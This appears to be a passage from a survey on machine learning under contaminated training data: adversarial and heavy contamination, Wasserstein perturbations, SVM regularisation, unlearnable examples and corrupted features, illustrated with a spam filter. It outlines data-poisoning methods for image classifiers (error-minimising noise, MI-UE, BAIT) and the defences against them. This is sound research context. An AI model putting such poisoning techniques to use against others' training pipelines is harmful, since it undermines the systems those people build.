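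These running times are polynomial in d but far from practical, since 1/ε⁸ is 100 million at ε = 0.1. Other algorithms are faster because their guarantee is weaker. Huang and Juba note that for adversarial labels and Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms can learn a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times that of the best halfspace.

For uniformly distributed yes/no features, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives a method that also tolerates replaced examples. The method uses Blanc and Valiant's equivalence between adaptive and oblivious adversaries, so it only has to handle independent draws from a distribution within η of the clean one. It treats the most influential features separately from the rest.

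### Reaching η by online optimisation

In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues solved the problem that *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* had left open. When the clean distribution is known, their method efficiently reaches η + ε by calling ERM.

As before, the learner estimates for every rule c how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if c is true. A classifier's excess against c is the amount by which its error against c exceeds this estimate. The goal is a classifier whose excess is at most about ε against every rule. Finding one previously required a search through mixtures of majority votes. Klivans and colleagues replaced this search with online optimisation, in which an algorithm makes a decision in each round, receives a score, and adjusts. Over many rounds, its average score comes close to that of the best fixed decision in hindsight.

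Here the decision is how to weight the rules. The learner starts with all the weight on one arbitrary rule, and in each round it does the following:

- It builds a classifier that answers each message by majority vote of rules drawn according to the current weights.
- It calculates this classifier's excess against each rule. A lemma from *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* guarantees that the weighted average of these figures is at most about ε.
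- It adds up each rule's excess over all rounds so far, with a correction that prevents abrupt changes, and moves some weight to the rule with the highest total.

The last step increases the weight, in later votes, of the rules that earlier votes contradicted too often. The final hypothesis classifies each message with the classifier from a randomly chosen round.

Because the weighted average is at most about ε in every round, the guarantee for online optimisation implies that no single rule has an average excess much above ε. This includes the true rule, even though the learner never identifies it. The estimated corruption for the true rule is at most about η, so the final hypothesis has an error of at most about η + ε.

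The learner can find the rule with the highest total in one call to ERM, because the total is a weighted sum of the rule's outputs on the training and reference inputs. The learner relabels and reweights these inputs, and ERM returns the rule that fits them best. The proof uses about (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or 81 trillion at ε = 0.1.

The earlier vote of seven rules takes far fewer calls and needs no reference sample, but guarantees only about 3η/2 under nasty noise.

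For halfspaces, each ERM call is an NP-hard problem, so Klivans and colleagues also gave a version without ERM that replaces the weighted rules with a polynomial. In each round, the classifier is the sign of the current polynomial, and the learner moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that raises the excess fastest.

In this version, the learner filters the data again in every round, using the current weights. Filtering once at the start isn't enough because the corruption estimate gives rows different weights depending on the current polynomial, while the 2025 filter controls only unweighted averages. Across all rounds, the filter removes at most about as many clean rows as planted ones, so repeated filtering doesn't use up the clean data.

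For one halfspace with Gaussian inputs or uniform yes/no features, the new method reaches η + ε in time d raised to a power of order 1/ε². For intersections of k halfspaces, the power is of order log(k)/ε². At ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, while the corresponding term in the earlier bound is 100 million. But with only ten features, a power of 100 still means 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer can run, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what polynomial time allows than for filtering mail.

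An earlier version of the proof, written without AI, required a stronger kind of polynomial approximation. The authors then thought of reweighting the filter in each round, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for ordinary approximations.

The paper also shows that full contamination is not fundamentally harder than adversarial labels for statistical-query algorithms, a large group of algorithms that use only estimated averages over the data, never individual examples. For Gaussian inputs or uniform yes/no features, if such an algorithm can efficiently learn a natural class from adversarial labels, the class can also be learned efficiently when the adversary can replace whole examples. The conversion can add a lot of computing time, because if polynomials of degree ℓ are enough for label errors, the general bound for full contamination uses degree ℓ²/ε⁴.

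### When planted examples outnumber clean ones

An error guarantee of 2η is trivial once the adversary controls half the data, because 2η is then at least 1. For such cases, Klivans and colleagues introduced heavy contamination in their 2025 paper. The adversary sees m clean examples and can add others, up to a total of Qm, but can't remove any. At Q = 5, the adversary can add four examples for every clean one.

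Let opt be the smallest share of the whole contaminated dataset that any rule in the class gets wrong. The guarantee is an error of at most Q·opt + ε on clean data. Suppose there are 1,000 clean and 4,000 planted messages, and the best rule gets 100 of the 5,000 wrong. Then opt is 2 per cent, Q is 5, and the error is at most 10 per cent plus ε, since all 100 mistakes could fall on the 1,000 clean messages.

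The guarantee is therefore useful only if some rule fits almost all the data, including the planted part. If the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in this example, Q·opt is 100 per cent.

No learner can do much better. For any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q·opt, even if some rule fits the clean data perfectly. If the class contains every labelling of a finite set of inputs, no learner that returns a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below Q·opt, because it can't distinguish clean examples from added ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clean messages are copies of v, all correctly labelled, and the adversary adds 100 copies with the opposite label. The best rule makes 100 mistakes on the 1,100 messages, so Q·opt is 10 per cent. A deterministic classifier may mislabel every clean copy of v, giving an error of 10 per cent on the clean messages. Labelling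 v by a coin toss would halve that error on average.

The algorithm uses the same filter with a much larger R. With R = 2, the filter might delete one clean row for every planted one, which could eliminate the clean data if most rows are planted. Klivans and colleagues set R to 2Q/ε, so the filter removes at most about an ε fraction of the clean rows.

They also need a stronger approximation, called sandwiching. One polynomial must lie on or above the rule for every input, another must lie on or below it, and the average gap between them on clean inputs must be small. In the bounded case, the learner could tolerate each remaining planted row doing as much harm as a flipped label, because there were at most ηm of them. Here there may be several times as many planted rows as clean ones, so those that the best rule gets right must add almost nothing to the distance. The filter ensures this by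 keeping the average gap small on the remaining data.

The table compares the running times for an excess error of 0.1.

| Concept class | Clean inputs | Only labels wrong | Examples replaced at rate η | Heavy contamination, Q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | d^O(log k) | d^O(log k) | d^O(k⁶) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform yes/no features | 2^Õ(√d) | 2^Õ(√d) | At least 2^Ω(d) |

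Monotone functions show that ordinary approximation isn't enough under heavy contamination. If the features are warning signs of spam, a rule is monotone when adding a sign never changes a message's label from spam to legitimate. Suppose the true rule marks either every message or no message as spam. Both rules are monotone. The adversary adds m random messages with the opposite label to the m clean ones. The data then look the same under both rules, so the learner can only guess which one is true.

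Yet some monotone rule almost certainly fits all 2m examples. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two messages only if one of them has every warning sign that the other has. With 100 possible signs and 10,000 random messages, the chance of any such pair is at most about 3 in 100,000. If there is no such pair, opt is zero and the guarantee requires an error of at most ε, which no learner can achieve by guessing. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner needs a number of clean examples exponential in d to meet the guarantee, even for ε = 0.25 and Q = 2. If examples were instead replaced at rate η, the same situation would correspond to η = ½, and every classifier would meet the bound 2η + ε because it exceeds 1.

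### Checking the assumption about the inputs

All these algorithms assume that the clean inputs follow a known distribution. A tolerant tester-learner checks this assumption on the data it receives. It either rejects the data or returns a classifier, and it must return a classifier whenever the input distribution is within total-variation distance τ of the assumed one.

Klivans and colleagues built such a learner by running their filter and rejecting the data if the filter deletes more than a fraction τ + ε/2 of the rows. When the learner accepts, its error on the distribution that produced the training data is at most that of the best rule plus τ + ε. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Their method was the first to achieve this for halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution, even without tolerance for small deviations.

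### Barriers to faster algorithms

The steep dependence on ε is at least partly unavoidable. Huang and Juba studied adversarial labels, Gaussian inputs and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the average input. They proved that no algorithm with running time polynomial in d can guarantee an error within 1/(log d)^(½+c) of the best such halfspace, for any constant c > 0, if learning with errors (LWE) is as hard as cryptographers believe. In LWE, the task is to detect a secret behind linear equations whose results contain small random errors. The tolerance ruled out by this theorem shrinks very slowly as d grows, since 1/√(log d) is still about 27 per cent with a million features.

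The proof turns LWE equations into labelled examples. If the equations contain a secret, the halfspace in the secret's direction predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing, whereas no halfspace does so if the equations are random. A sufficiently accurate learner could therefore distinguish the two cases and solve LWE.

This hardness result doesn't directly limit learners with an error of 2η + ε, because it concerns error measured against the corrupted labels. Those labels differ from the true rule on up to a fraction η of inputs, so such a learner may disagree with them on up to 3η + ε of inputs. But the 2025 filter also works when no rule fits the clean data perfectly, with an error of 2η plus the best rule's clean error plus ε. At η = 0 this becomes ordinary agnostic learning, so the hardness result applies to this broader guarantee.

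Other barriers are specific to one method. Some halfspace learners reduce the weight of suspected outliers and then minimise the hinge loss, which penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. One existing learner of this kind has a filter that checks only the variance of the data in each direction, and it is proved to tolerate malicious noise only up to a rate of 2⁻³², about one example in four billion.

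*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* shows how an adversary can get past the variance check. Suppose η is 1 per cent and the clean data include two small clusters on opposite sides of the centre, each ten standard deviations away. The adversary plants examples with harmful labels inside these clusters. Their contribution to the variance stays within the limit, and a filter that ignores labels can't tell them from the clean examples. Because they are so far out, they pull on the boundary as strongly as 10 per cent of the data would at one standard deviation.

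In general, this pull is of order √η for a variance check. Checking higher moments, up to degree 2t, reduces it to η^(1−1/(2t)) times a constant that grows with t. At η = 1 per cent, using fourth moments lowers the power of η from 10 to 3.2 per cent. However, the running time grows exponentially with t. The barrier applies only to learners that use such moments to detect outliers.

Even when labels are flipped at random, the data can contain more information than an efficient algorithm can extract. For Massart noise and Gaussian inputs, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that statistical-query algorithms need time d^Ω(log(1/ε)) for general halfspaces. If the boundary passes through the average input and the flip rate stays a fixed distance below one half, time polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough.

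*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, November 2026) examines a similar gap for random classification noise when one class is rare. If the share of spam in the mail is close to ε, about d/ε examples contain enough information to learn the halfspace for d features, but a statistical-query lower bound suggests that efficient algorithms need about d/ε². With 1,000 features and ε = 1 per cent, this means about 10 million examples instead of 100,000.

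They trace the difficulty to finding a rough initial direction. On clean data, averaging the messages with the rarer label gives a good one, because spam lies far out on one side. Random flips dilute this average with legitimate messages. If 1 per cent of 100,000 messages are spam and annotators mislabel 10 per cent of all messages at random, only 900 of the 10,800 messages labelled spam are actually spam.

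Mistakes that become rarer with distance from the boundary do less harm, even if labels right at the boundary are almost random. Legitimate messages wrongly labelled as spam then tend to lie towards the spam side, so their average still points in roughly the right direction. Mazumdar and colleagues find the initial direction using about d/ε examples from careful annotators, who make this kind of mistake. They then need only about d/ε + 1/ε² examples with random label flips to finish. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when all the examples have random label flips.

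## What happens when every training example can be moved a little?

The guarantees so far depend on the share of examples that the adversary controls. In the data perturbation scenario, the adversary controls all of them, but can move each only a short distance and can't change its label. A linear classifier loses little accuracy if that distance is small compared with the gap between the classes. Image classifiers can lose almost all of it to changes too small to see, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up.

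### Two limits on movement

The stricter limit applies to each example: ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ in every row. This is the set Perturb(S), with ρ in place of r. The looser limit applies to the average:

(1/m) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ.

An adversary who obeys the per-example limit also obeys the average limit, but the average limit lets them leave most messages alone and move a few a long way. With 10,000 messages and an average limit of 0.01 links per message, they could add 100 links to a single message.

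To state the average limit for distributions, we need a way to measure how far one distribution has moved from another. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing the two. Suppose three clean messages have 1, 4 and 8 links, and the contaminated ones have 2, 4 and 10. Three of the six possible pairings are:

| Pairing | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
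| 1→2, 4→4, 8→10 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 |
| 1→4, 4→2, 8→10 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| 1→2, 4→10, 8→4 | 1, 6, 4 | 3.67 |

No pairing has a lower average than the first, so W₁ is 1. The per-example limit corresponds to W∞, which minimises the largest distance in the pairing instead of the average, and W∞ is 2 here. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) rules out label changes by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity.

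Under Wasserstein contamination, the adversary may replace the clean distribution with any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of it. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes this as a small but systematic perturbation of the entire sample, whereas Huber contamination allows unlimited changes to a small part of it.

The contamination rate η is useless when every example can move a little. If a faulty counter adds 0.001 links to every message, every row has changed, so η is 1 and the guarantee of 2η is uninformative. The total-variation distance between the clean and contaminated distributions is also 1 if no two original counts differ by exactly 0.001. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) explains that total variation depends only on whether two points are equal, not how far apart they are. Conversely, moving one message in a million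 by a billion links gives a total-variation distance of at most one in a million but a Wasserstein distance of up to 1,000.

### What movement costs a linear rule

A linear rule, or halfspace, with feature weights w marks a message with features x as spam if w·x + b is positive. If the label y is +1 for spam and −1 otherwise, the rule's hinge loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). The loss is at least 1 whenever the rule is wrong, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate.

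Moving an example from x to x′ changes w·x by at most ‖w‖·‖x′ − x‖, and the hinge loss changes by no more than that. If the weight norm ‖w‖ is at most B and the average movement is at most ρ, the average hinge loss therefore changes by at most ρB.

Let L(w) be the average hinge loss on the clean sample and L′(w) the average on the moved one, with the offset b included in the choice of rule. The learner picks the rule ŵ with the lowest L′, although another rule w\* may have the lowest L. Then

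L(ŵ) ≤ L′(ŵ) + ρB ≤ L′(w\*) + ρB ≤ L(w\*) + 2ρB.

Training on moved data therefore gives a clean hinge loss at most 2ρB above that of the best rule. If B is 2, ρ is 0.05 and the best rule has a clean hinge loss of 0.03, the learner's loss is at most 0.23, so it misclassifies at most 23 per cent of the clean training examples. For new mail, the bound increases by the usual ε.

The derivation uses only movement along w, so it also covers a stronger adversary. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) limits the average movement in each direction separately, instead of the average length of the whole movement. Suppose random noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each of 10,000 features. A typical message moves a distance of about 10, but its average movement is only about 0.08 in any fixed direction, including w, the only direction that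 affects a linear rule.

### When the classes are far apart

If the gap between the classes is wide enough, a learner can still separate them after the examples move, rather than only limit its loss. Suppose some linear boundary has a margin of at least γ on the clean training data, meaning that every example is on the correct side and at least γ away from the boundary. After the adversary moves each example by at most ρ, the same boundary still has a margin of at least γ − ρ. A maximum-margin learner, which picks the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, will therefore find one with at least that margin on the moved data.

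Moving each example back to its original position brings it closer to the learned boundary by at most ρ, so the clean example still has a margin of at least γ − 2ρ. If ρ is below γ/2, this margin is positive and the learner classifies every clean training example correctly.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because movement parallel to the boundary may do no harm. With a single feature, the learned threshold is halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so it can shift by at most ρ, and any ρ below γ is safe. In the toy filter, the nearest messages have four and five links, so the margin is ½. Adding one link to every message moved the threshold past the message with five links, which caused the 10 per cent error in the earlier table.

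An average limit can't give the same guarantee, because the adversary could spend the whole budget dragging one message far across the boundary.

### Why tiny changes can add up

Whether a movement is small depends on how we measure it. Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each changes by 8/255, or 0.031, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

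An example from Tao and colleagues shows how this harms a linear classifier. One strong feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak features average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with standard deviation 1. Together, the weak features carry as much information as the strong one, and the best classifier on clean data has an error of 7.9 per cent.

If the adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, each feature's class averages swap signs. The best classifier for the moved data then treats each weak feature as evidence for the opposite class. On clean data, the weak features exactly cancel the evidence from the strong feature, and the error is 50 per cent. With 40,000 weak features, the error is 91 per cent.

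Strengthening the weak features does less harm, but it still does some because the learner then relies on them too much. If the adversary shifts them by 0.02 towards the label, the error with 10,000 weak features is 10.3 per cent.

These results are consistent with the bounds for linear rules. A shift of 0.02 in each of 10,000 features is a Euclidean movement of 2, while the class averages are only 2.83 apart. If the limit on movement applies to each feature separately, ρB still bounds the change in hinge loss, but B must limit the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when a rule uses many features.

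### Training against the worst nearby input

Tao and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any classifier, linear or not. Define the adversarial error within radius ρ as the share of examples for which the classifier mislabels at least one input at distance ρ or less. If the adversary moved each example by at most ρ, then

clean error ≤ adversarial error on the moved data within radius ρ.

The proof is that the clean version of each example lies within ρ of the moved one, so any classifier that gets the clean version wrong also makes an adversarial mistake on the moved one.

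This justifies adversarial training, in which the learner repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains on the changed version. Researchers developed it to protect classifiers from altered inputs at the time of use. In the example with weak features, the best linear rule against changes of 0.02 per feature uses only the strong feature, so its clean error is 15.9 per cent however many weak features there are.

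The bound is useful only if the adversarial error is small. Every input within ρ of a moved example is within 2ρ of that example's clean version. So if some rule in the class stays correct when clean inputs move by up to 2ρ, it has no adversarial error on the moved data. A learner that minimises adversarial error will then have zero clean error. For linear rules, this condition is equivalent to a margin above 2ρ.

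The learner also needs a training radius at least as large as the adversary's limit. Otherwise the clean input may lie outside the region that training covers, and the bound can fail. The bound still holds if the radius is too large, but it may be loose. If only the average movement is limited, to ρ, at most a share ρ/r of the examples can have moved further than r, so the clean error is at most the adversarial error within radius r plus ρ/r. With ρ = 0.05 and a training radius of r = 1, the added term is 5 percentage points.

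For deep networks, the search for the most damaging change is approximate, so the true adversarial error may be high even when the measured error is low.

### Regularisation as protection against movement

Support vector machines (SVMs) already protect against movement without an explicit search. They minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, which is a form of regularisation. The usual explanation is that the penalty keeps the rule simple and so prevents overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also exactly the cost of the worst movement:

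largest average hinge loss after moving the data by ρ on average = average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖.

Suppose the rule already misclassifies some example. Each unit of further movement in the worst direction adds ‖w‖ to its hinge loss, so an adversary who uses the total budget mρ on that example adds mρ‖w‖ to the summed loss. No other use of the budget adds more, because a unit of movement adds at most ‖w‖ to the loss of any example.

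A learner that receives moved data can add the penalty ρ‖w‖ to its hinge loss and minimise the sum. The clean sample is within the allowed perturbation of the moved one, so the penalised loss is never below the clean hinge loss.

The equality depends on several conditions:

- The data must not be linearly separable. If a rule classifies every example correctly with room to spare, small movements may add nothing to the loss, and ρ‖w‖ is only an upper bound.
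- The limit must apply to total movement. If every example could move by the whole budget, the penalty might have to be m times as large, which would usually make the learner far too cautious.
- The penalty must use the norm that matches the movement. A Euclidean limit on movement leads to a Euclidean penalty, and a limit on the largest change to any feature leads to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

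Standard SVMs penalise the squared norm, but Xu and colleagues note that this is equivalent to penalising the norm itself if the strength of the penalty is adjusted. The result also extends to kernel SVMs, which draw a linear boundary after transforming the features, but the limit on movement then applies in the transformed space. With a Gaussian kernel, the transformed data are always separable, so the penalty gives only an upper bound.

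The equivalence suggests choosing the penalty to suit the expected disturbance. Xu and colleagues propose splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences between them to choose the penalty's norm and strength.

### Unlearnable examples

Most experiments on data perturbation use photographs. The "adversary" is often the owner of the data, who wants to publish pictures without letting companies train on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, showed how to alter images so that a network trained on them performs poorly on ordinary images. They changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, a change people generally can't see, and left every label correct. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, calls attacks of this kind "clean-label poisoning".

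The method alternates between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the images to further reduce the network's loss. Once the loss on an image is close to zero, training on that image hardly changes the network. The added noise acts as a shortcut, since the network can predict the training labels from it instead of from the content of the picture.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, adding a different noise pattern to each training image reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 94.77 to 19.93 per cent. Using one noise pattern per class reduced it to 16.42 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

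The effect nearly disappears if even a fifth of the images are unaltered, as these results for per-image noise show:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy when training on all images | Accuracy when training on the unaltered ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The network learned little from the altered images, but it learned enough from the unaltered ones. An owner can still protect a whole category by altering every picture in it. When Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset, the system recognised those people in only 16 per cent of new photographs, compared with 86 per cent for the other 10,525 people.

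Adversarial training largely undid the damage. Huang and colleagues found that it brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to about 79 per cent. Tao and colleagues tested it against six attacks, with the same limit of 8/255 for attacker and defender:

| Change to the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a specially trained generator | 15.76% | 82.84% |
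| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Each image pushed towards its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, pushing towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, pushing towards the right class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 9 points, and the attacks then lowered it only slightly further. Under standard training, the random patterns did nearly as much damage as any other attack, although generating them took six seconds and required no knowledge of the classifier, while the specially trained generator took more than five days. As a defence, adding random noise during training raised accuracy against the random patterns to only 27.56 per cent.

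### Stronger attacks and cheaper defences

Later attackers designed their changes to survive adversarial training. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called MI-UE, which makes a network's internal features nearly identical for all images of the same class. The next table compares MI-UE on CIFAR-10 with two earlier attacks. All three change pixel values by up to 8/255, and the columns show the radius the defender used in training.

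| Training images | Standard training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising noise, from 2021 | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Stable unlearnable examples (SEM) | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

The bound of Tao and colleagues applies only in the last column, where the defender's radius matches the attacker's. Even there, accuracy under MI-UE is 14.5 points lower than with adversarial training on clean images. This is consistent with the bound, which keeps the clean error no higher than the adversarial error, though the adversarial error may itself be high. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result for a different attack, where adversarial training reached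 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original examples.

JPEG compression, a much simpler defence that removes fine detail from images, worked better against MI-UE. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the training images at seven quality settings, accuracy recovered to an average of 82.65 per cent, compared with 83.87 per cent for clean images compressed in the same way. They concede that getting past such defences remains an open problem.

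Unlearnable examples may not work only by planting simple shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, linear classifiers trained on such images still reached more than 30 per cent accuracy, while deep networks fell to about 10 per cent. An alternative explanation is that the attacks reduce the mutual information between a network's features for clean and altered images, which is how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across the attacks tested, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78), which supports this explanation but doesn't establish the cause. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers, so an attacker doesn't need a deep network.

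These attacks also tend to be weaker against pretrained networks. Most experiments train a network from scratch, but developers often start with one that already recognises many objects. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 61.82 per cent with the 2021 noise and up to 82.72 per cent with other existing attacks, compared with 84.10 per cent with clean images. As the researchers progressively replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, the attacks became more effective.

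The BAIT attack targets pretrained networks. It simulates fine-tuning on the true labels, then adjusts the noise so that adding one class's pattern to an image of another class makes the network predict the pattern's class. The network thus learns to follow the pattern even when its pretraining would lead it to a different answer. BAIT lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40 per cent and that of three other pretrained networks to between 14.82 and 22.14 per cent.

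Protection can also fail when the developer trains a model for a task the owner didn't plan for. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) finds that existing methods don't keep data unlearnable for models that learn several tasks at once. Owners can't revise images that others have already copied, so they have to anticipate the developer's network, training method and preprocessing.

### Movement and outliers together

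Real data may contain both kinds of error. Badly calibrated sensors shift every reading slightly, and a few broken ones produce meaningless values. In the combined model, the adversary first moves the examples within a limit ρ and then replaces a fraction η of them.

For classification, the earlier counting argument still works if the movement limit applies to each example and we count adversarial mistakes instead of ordinary ones. Suppose some rule in the class stays correct when any clean training input moves by up to 2ρ. On the contaminated sample, this rule makes adversarial mistakes within radius ρ only on replaced examples, so it makes at most ηm. The rule with the fewest adversarial mistakes therefore has an error of at most 2η on the clean sample, the same bound as when no examples move. But finding this rule is at least as hard as ERM, which is the special case ρ = 0.

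Methods that protect only against movement can fail badly on data with outliers. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, studied learners that minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within some Wasserstein distance of the data. They note that outliers can push these learners' excess loss to infinity even in simple regression. If the three contaminated messages above had 2, 4 and 1,000 links, their Wasserstein distance from the clean ones would be 331.

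Their solution is to measure the distance after correcting the fraction η of the data that contributes most to it. Correcting the message with 1,000 links leaves a distance of one third. If the variance of the clean data is at most 1 in every direction, the resulting learner's excess loss is at most of order

K(ρ + √(dη)),

where d is the number of features and K is the fastest rate at which the best rule's loss changes with its input. The term √(dη) is large for images, but often unnecessarily so. When the loss depends on only k weighted sums of the features, as it does for linear rules with a small k, the same three researchers reduce the term to √(kη) in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024). With 3,000 features and η = 1 per cent, √(dη) is about 5.5, while √(kη) is 0.1 for k = 1. Both bounds concern average loss, so they don't translate directly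 into the 2η limit on classification error.

Efficient algorithms were harder to find, even for estimating an average. If examples are only moved, the mean of the moved data is off by at most ρ. When the only contamination is outliers, algorithms can look for them by searching for directions with unusually high variance. But when both occur, moved examples that aren't outliers can also produce high variance. Moving one example in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 gives an average movement of only 0.1 but can add about 100 to the variance.

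Pittas and Pensia proved that existing outlier-robust algorithms reach the optimal error for some well-behaved distributions once one parameter is adjusted, which Nietert and colleagues had suspected no efficient algorithm could do. After the examples are moved, most of the sample still has well-behaved variance, and the algorithm can treat the few examples that moved far as additional outliers. The error is of the same order as the optimal error for outliers alone, plus ρ. For clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, the error is of order √η + ρ.

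Robust averages can also help train linear classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) allow for both outliers in the training data and movement between the clean data and the data the classifier will be used on. Like Xu and colleagues, they replace the worst movement with a penalty on the weights. Their algorithm uses a robust average of the examples each time it updates the weights. It runs in polynomial time and comes within order √η of the best achievable worst-case loss, if the clean data have bounded variance and the loss is convex and doesn't grow too fast.

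They argue that earlier combined models do not clearly distinguish these two sources of error. Outliers in the training data are errors to remove, but the classifier has to withstand shifts that occur after training. If a method treats both as uncertainty about future data, its guarantee may worsen as the number of features grows, or may not reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when ρ is zero.

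## What changes when only some features can be corrupted?

An adversary who controls only a few features can corrupt every training example and still leave most of the data untouched. The harm depends on where the bad values are. If they fill a few columns of the data table, a learner can ignore those columns or outweigh them with the others. If they are scattered across the table, there may be no clean column and few clean rows, and the learner has to use the relations between features to find the bad values.

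### Three feature models

Researchers use at least three different models of corrupted features. In all three, the labels stay correct.

- Fixed set: The adversary overwrites the same features, a set J, in every row. This is the scenario Feature(S).
- Per-row limit: The adversary overwrites up to k features in each row and can choose different ones each time.
- Cellwise contamination: Each entry in the table, called a cell, is bad with probability p, independently of the others.

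*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives the example of a network in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can alter that feature in every row, so the set of corruptible features is fixed. A spammer who forges a different header field in each message is limited in the number of features corrupted per row, and typing errors produce roughly cellwise contamination.

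The models differ even with the same number of bad cells. Suppose the table has 10,000 messages and 30 features, and about 10,000 of the 300,000 cells are bad.

| Model | Clean rows | Clean columns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of one feature | 0 | 29 |
| One feature per row | 0 | 0, if the adversary spreads the changes |
| Cellwise, p = 1/30 | about 3,600 | 0 |

The contamination rate η is the fraction of rows with any corruption, so it is 100 per cent in the first two cases and about 64 per cent in the last. The guarantee of 2η for replaced examples is useless in all three because 2η exceeds 100 per cent.

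An adversary who can corrupt up to k features in each row can imitate one who controls a fixed set of k features by choosing the same features every time. A guarantee against the first adversary therefore also holds against the second, but a guarantee against the second need not hold against the first.

### When the learner knows which features are suspect

A learner that ignores the features in J gets the same input whether or not the adversary has changed them, so it returns the same rule, L(S′) = L(S), for every S′ in Feature(S). Its worst-case error is its error on clean data without those features, and it loses only the information they held. In the toy filter, ignoring them gave an error of 20 per cent instead of 50.

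Ignoring a suspect feature can greatly increase the error when features matter only in combination. Suppose a message is spam exactly when two yes/no features differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Either feature alone is no better than guessing, so ignoring one raises the error from 0 to 50 per cent. But if another feature duplicates the suspect one, ignoring the suspect one doesn't increase the error.

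A column that is only partly unreliable may be worth keeping. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner has a reliability score for each column. The method multiplies every feature by a learned weight and penalises changes to the weights of unreliable features, so the network adapts to those features more slowly. Sabella and colleagues tested it on 50 datasets with about 10 per cent bad cells overall and 40 per cent in the worst columns. On the classification tasks, it improved the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 1 per cent over an ordinary network when the errors were random and by 1.9 per cent when they depended on the values. These gains are small, the errors weren't adversarial, and they didn't compare the method with dropping the worst columns.

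### Outvoting unknown features

Often the learner knows that some features may be corrupt but not which ones. Suppose two yes/no features in a spam filter both match the label in every training row. One is genuine and also matches the label on clean mail. The other is unrelated to spam, but the adversary has overwritten it with the label in the training data. The learner cannot tell which is which, and on clean mail the two disagree half the time. As in the earlier examples of indistinguishable rules, no learner can guarantee being right on more than half of those disagreements, so none can guarantee an error below 25 per cent. With a second genuine feature, the learner could follow the majority of the three and never be wrong.

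Hammoudeh and Lowd turned this idea into a general method, feature partition aggregation. The learner splits the features into disjoint groups and trains one classifier on each group, using all the rows and labels. The classifiers then vote on every new message.

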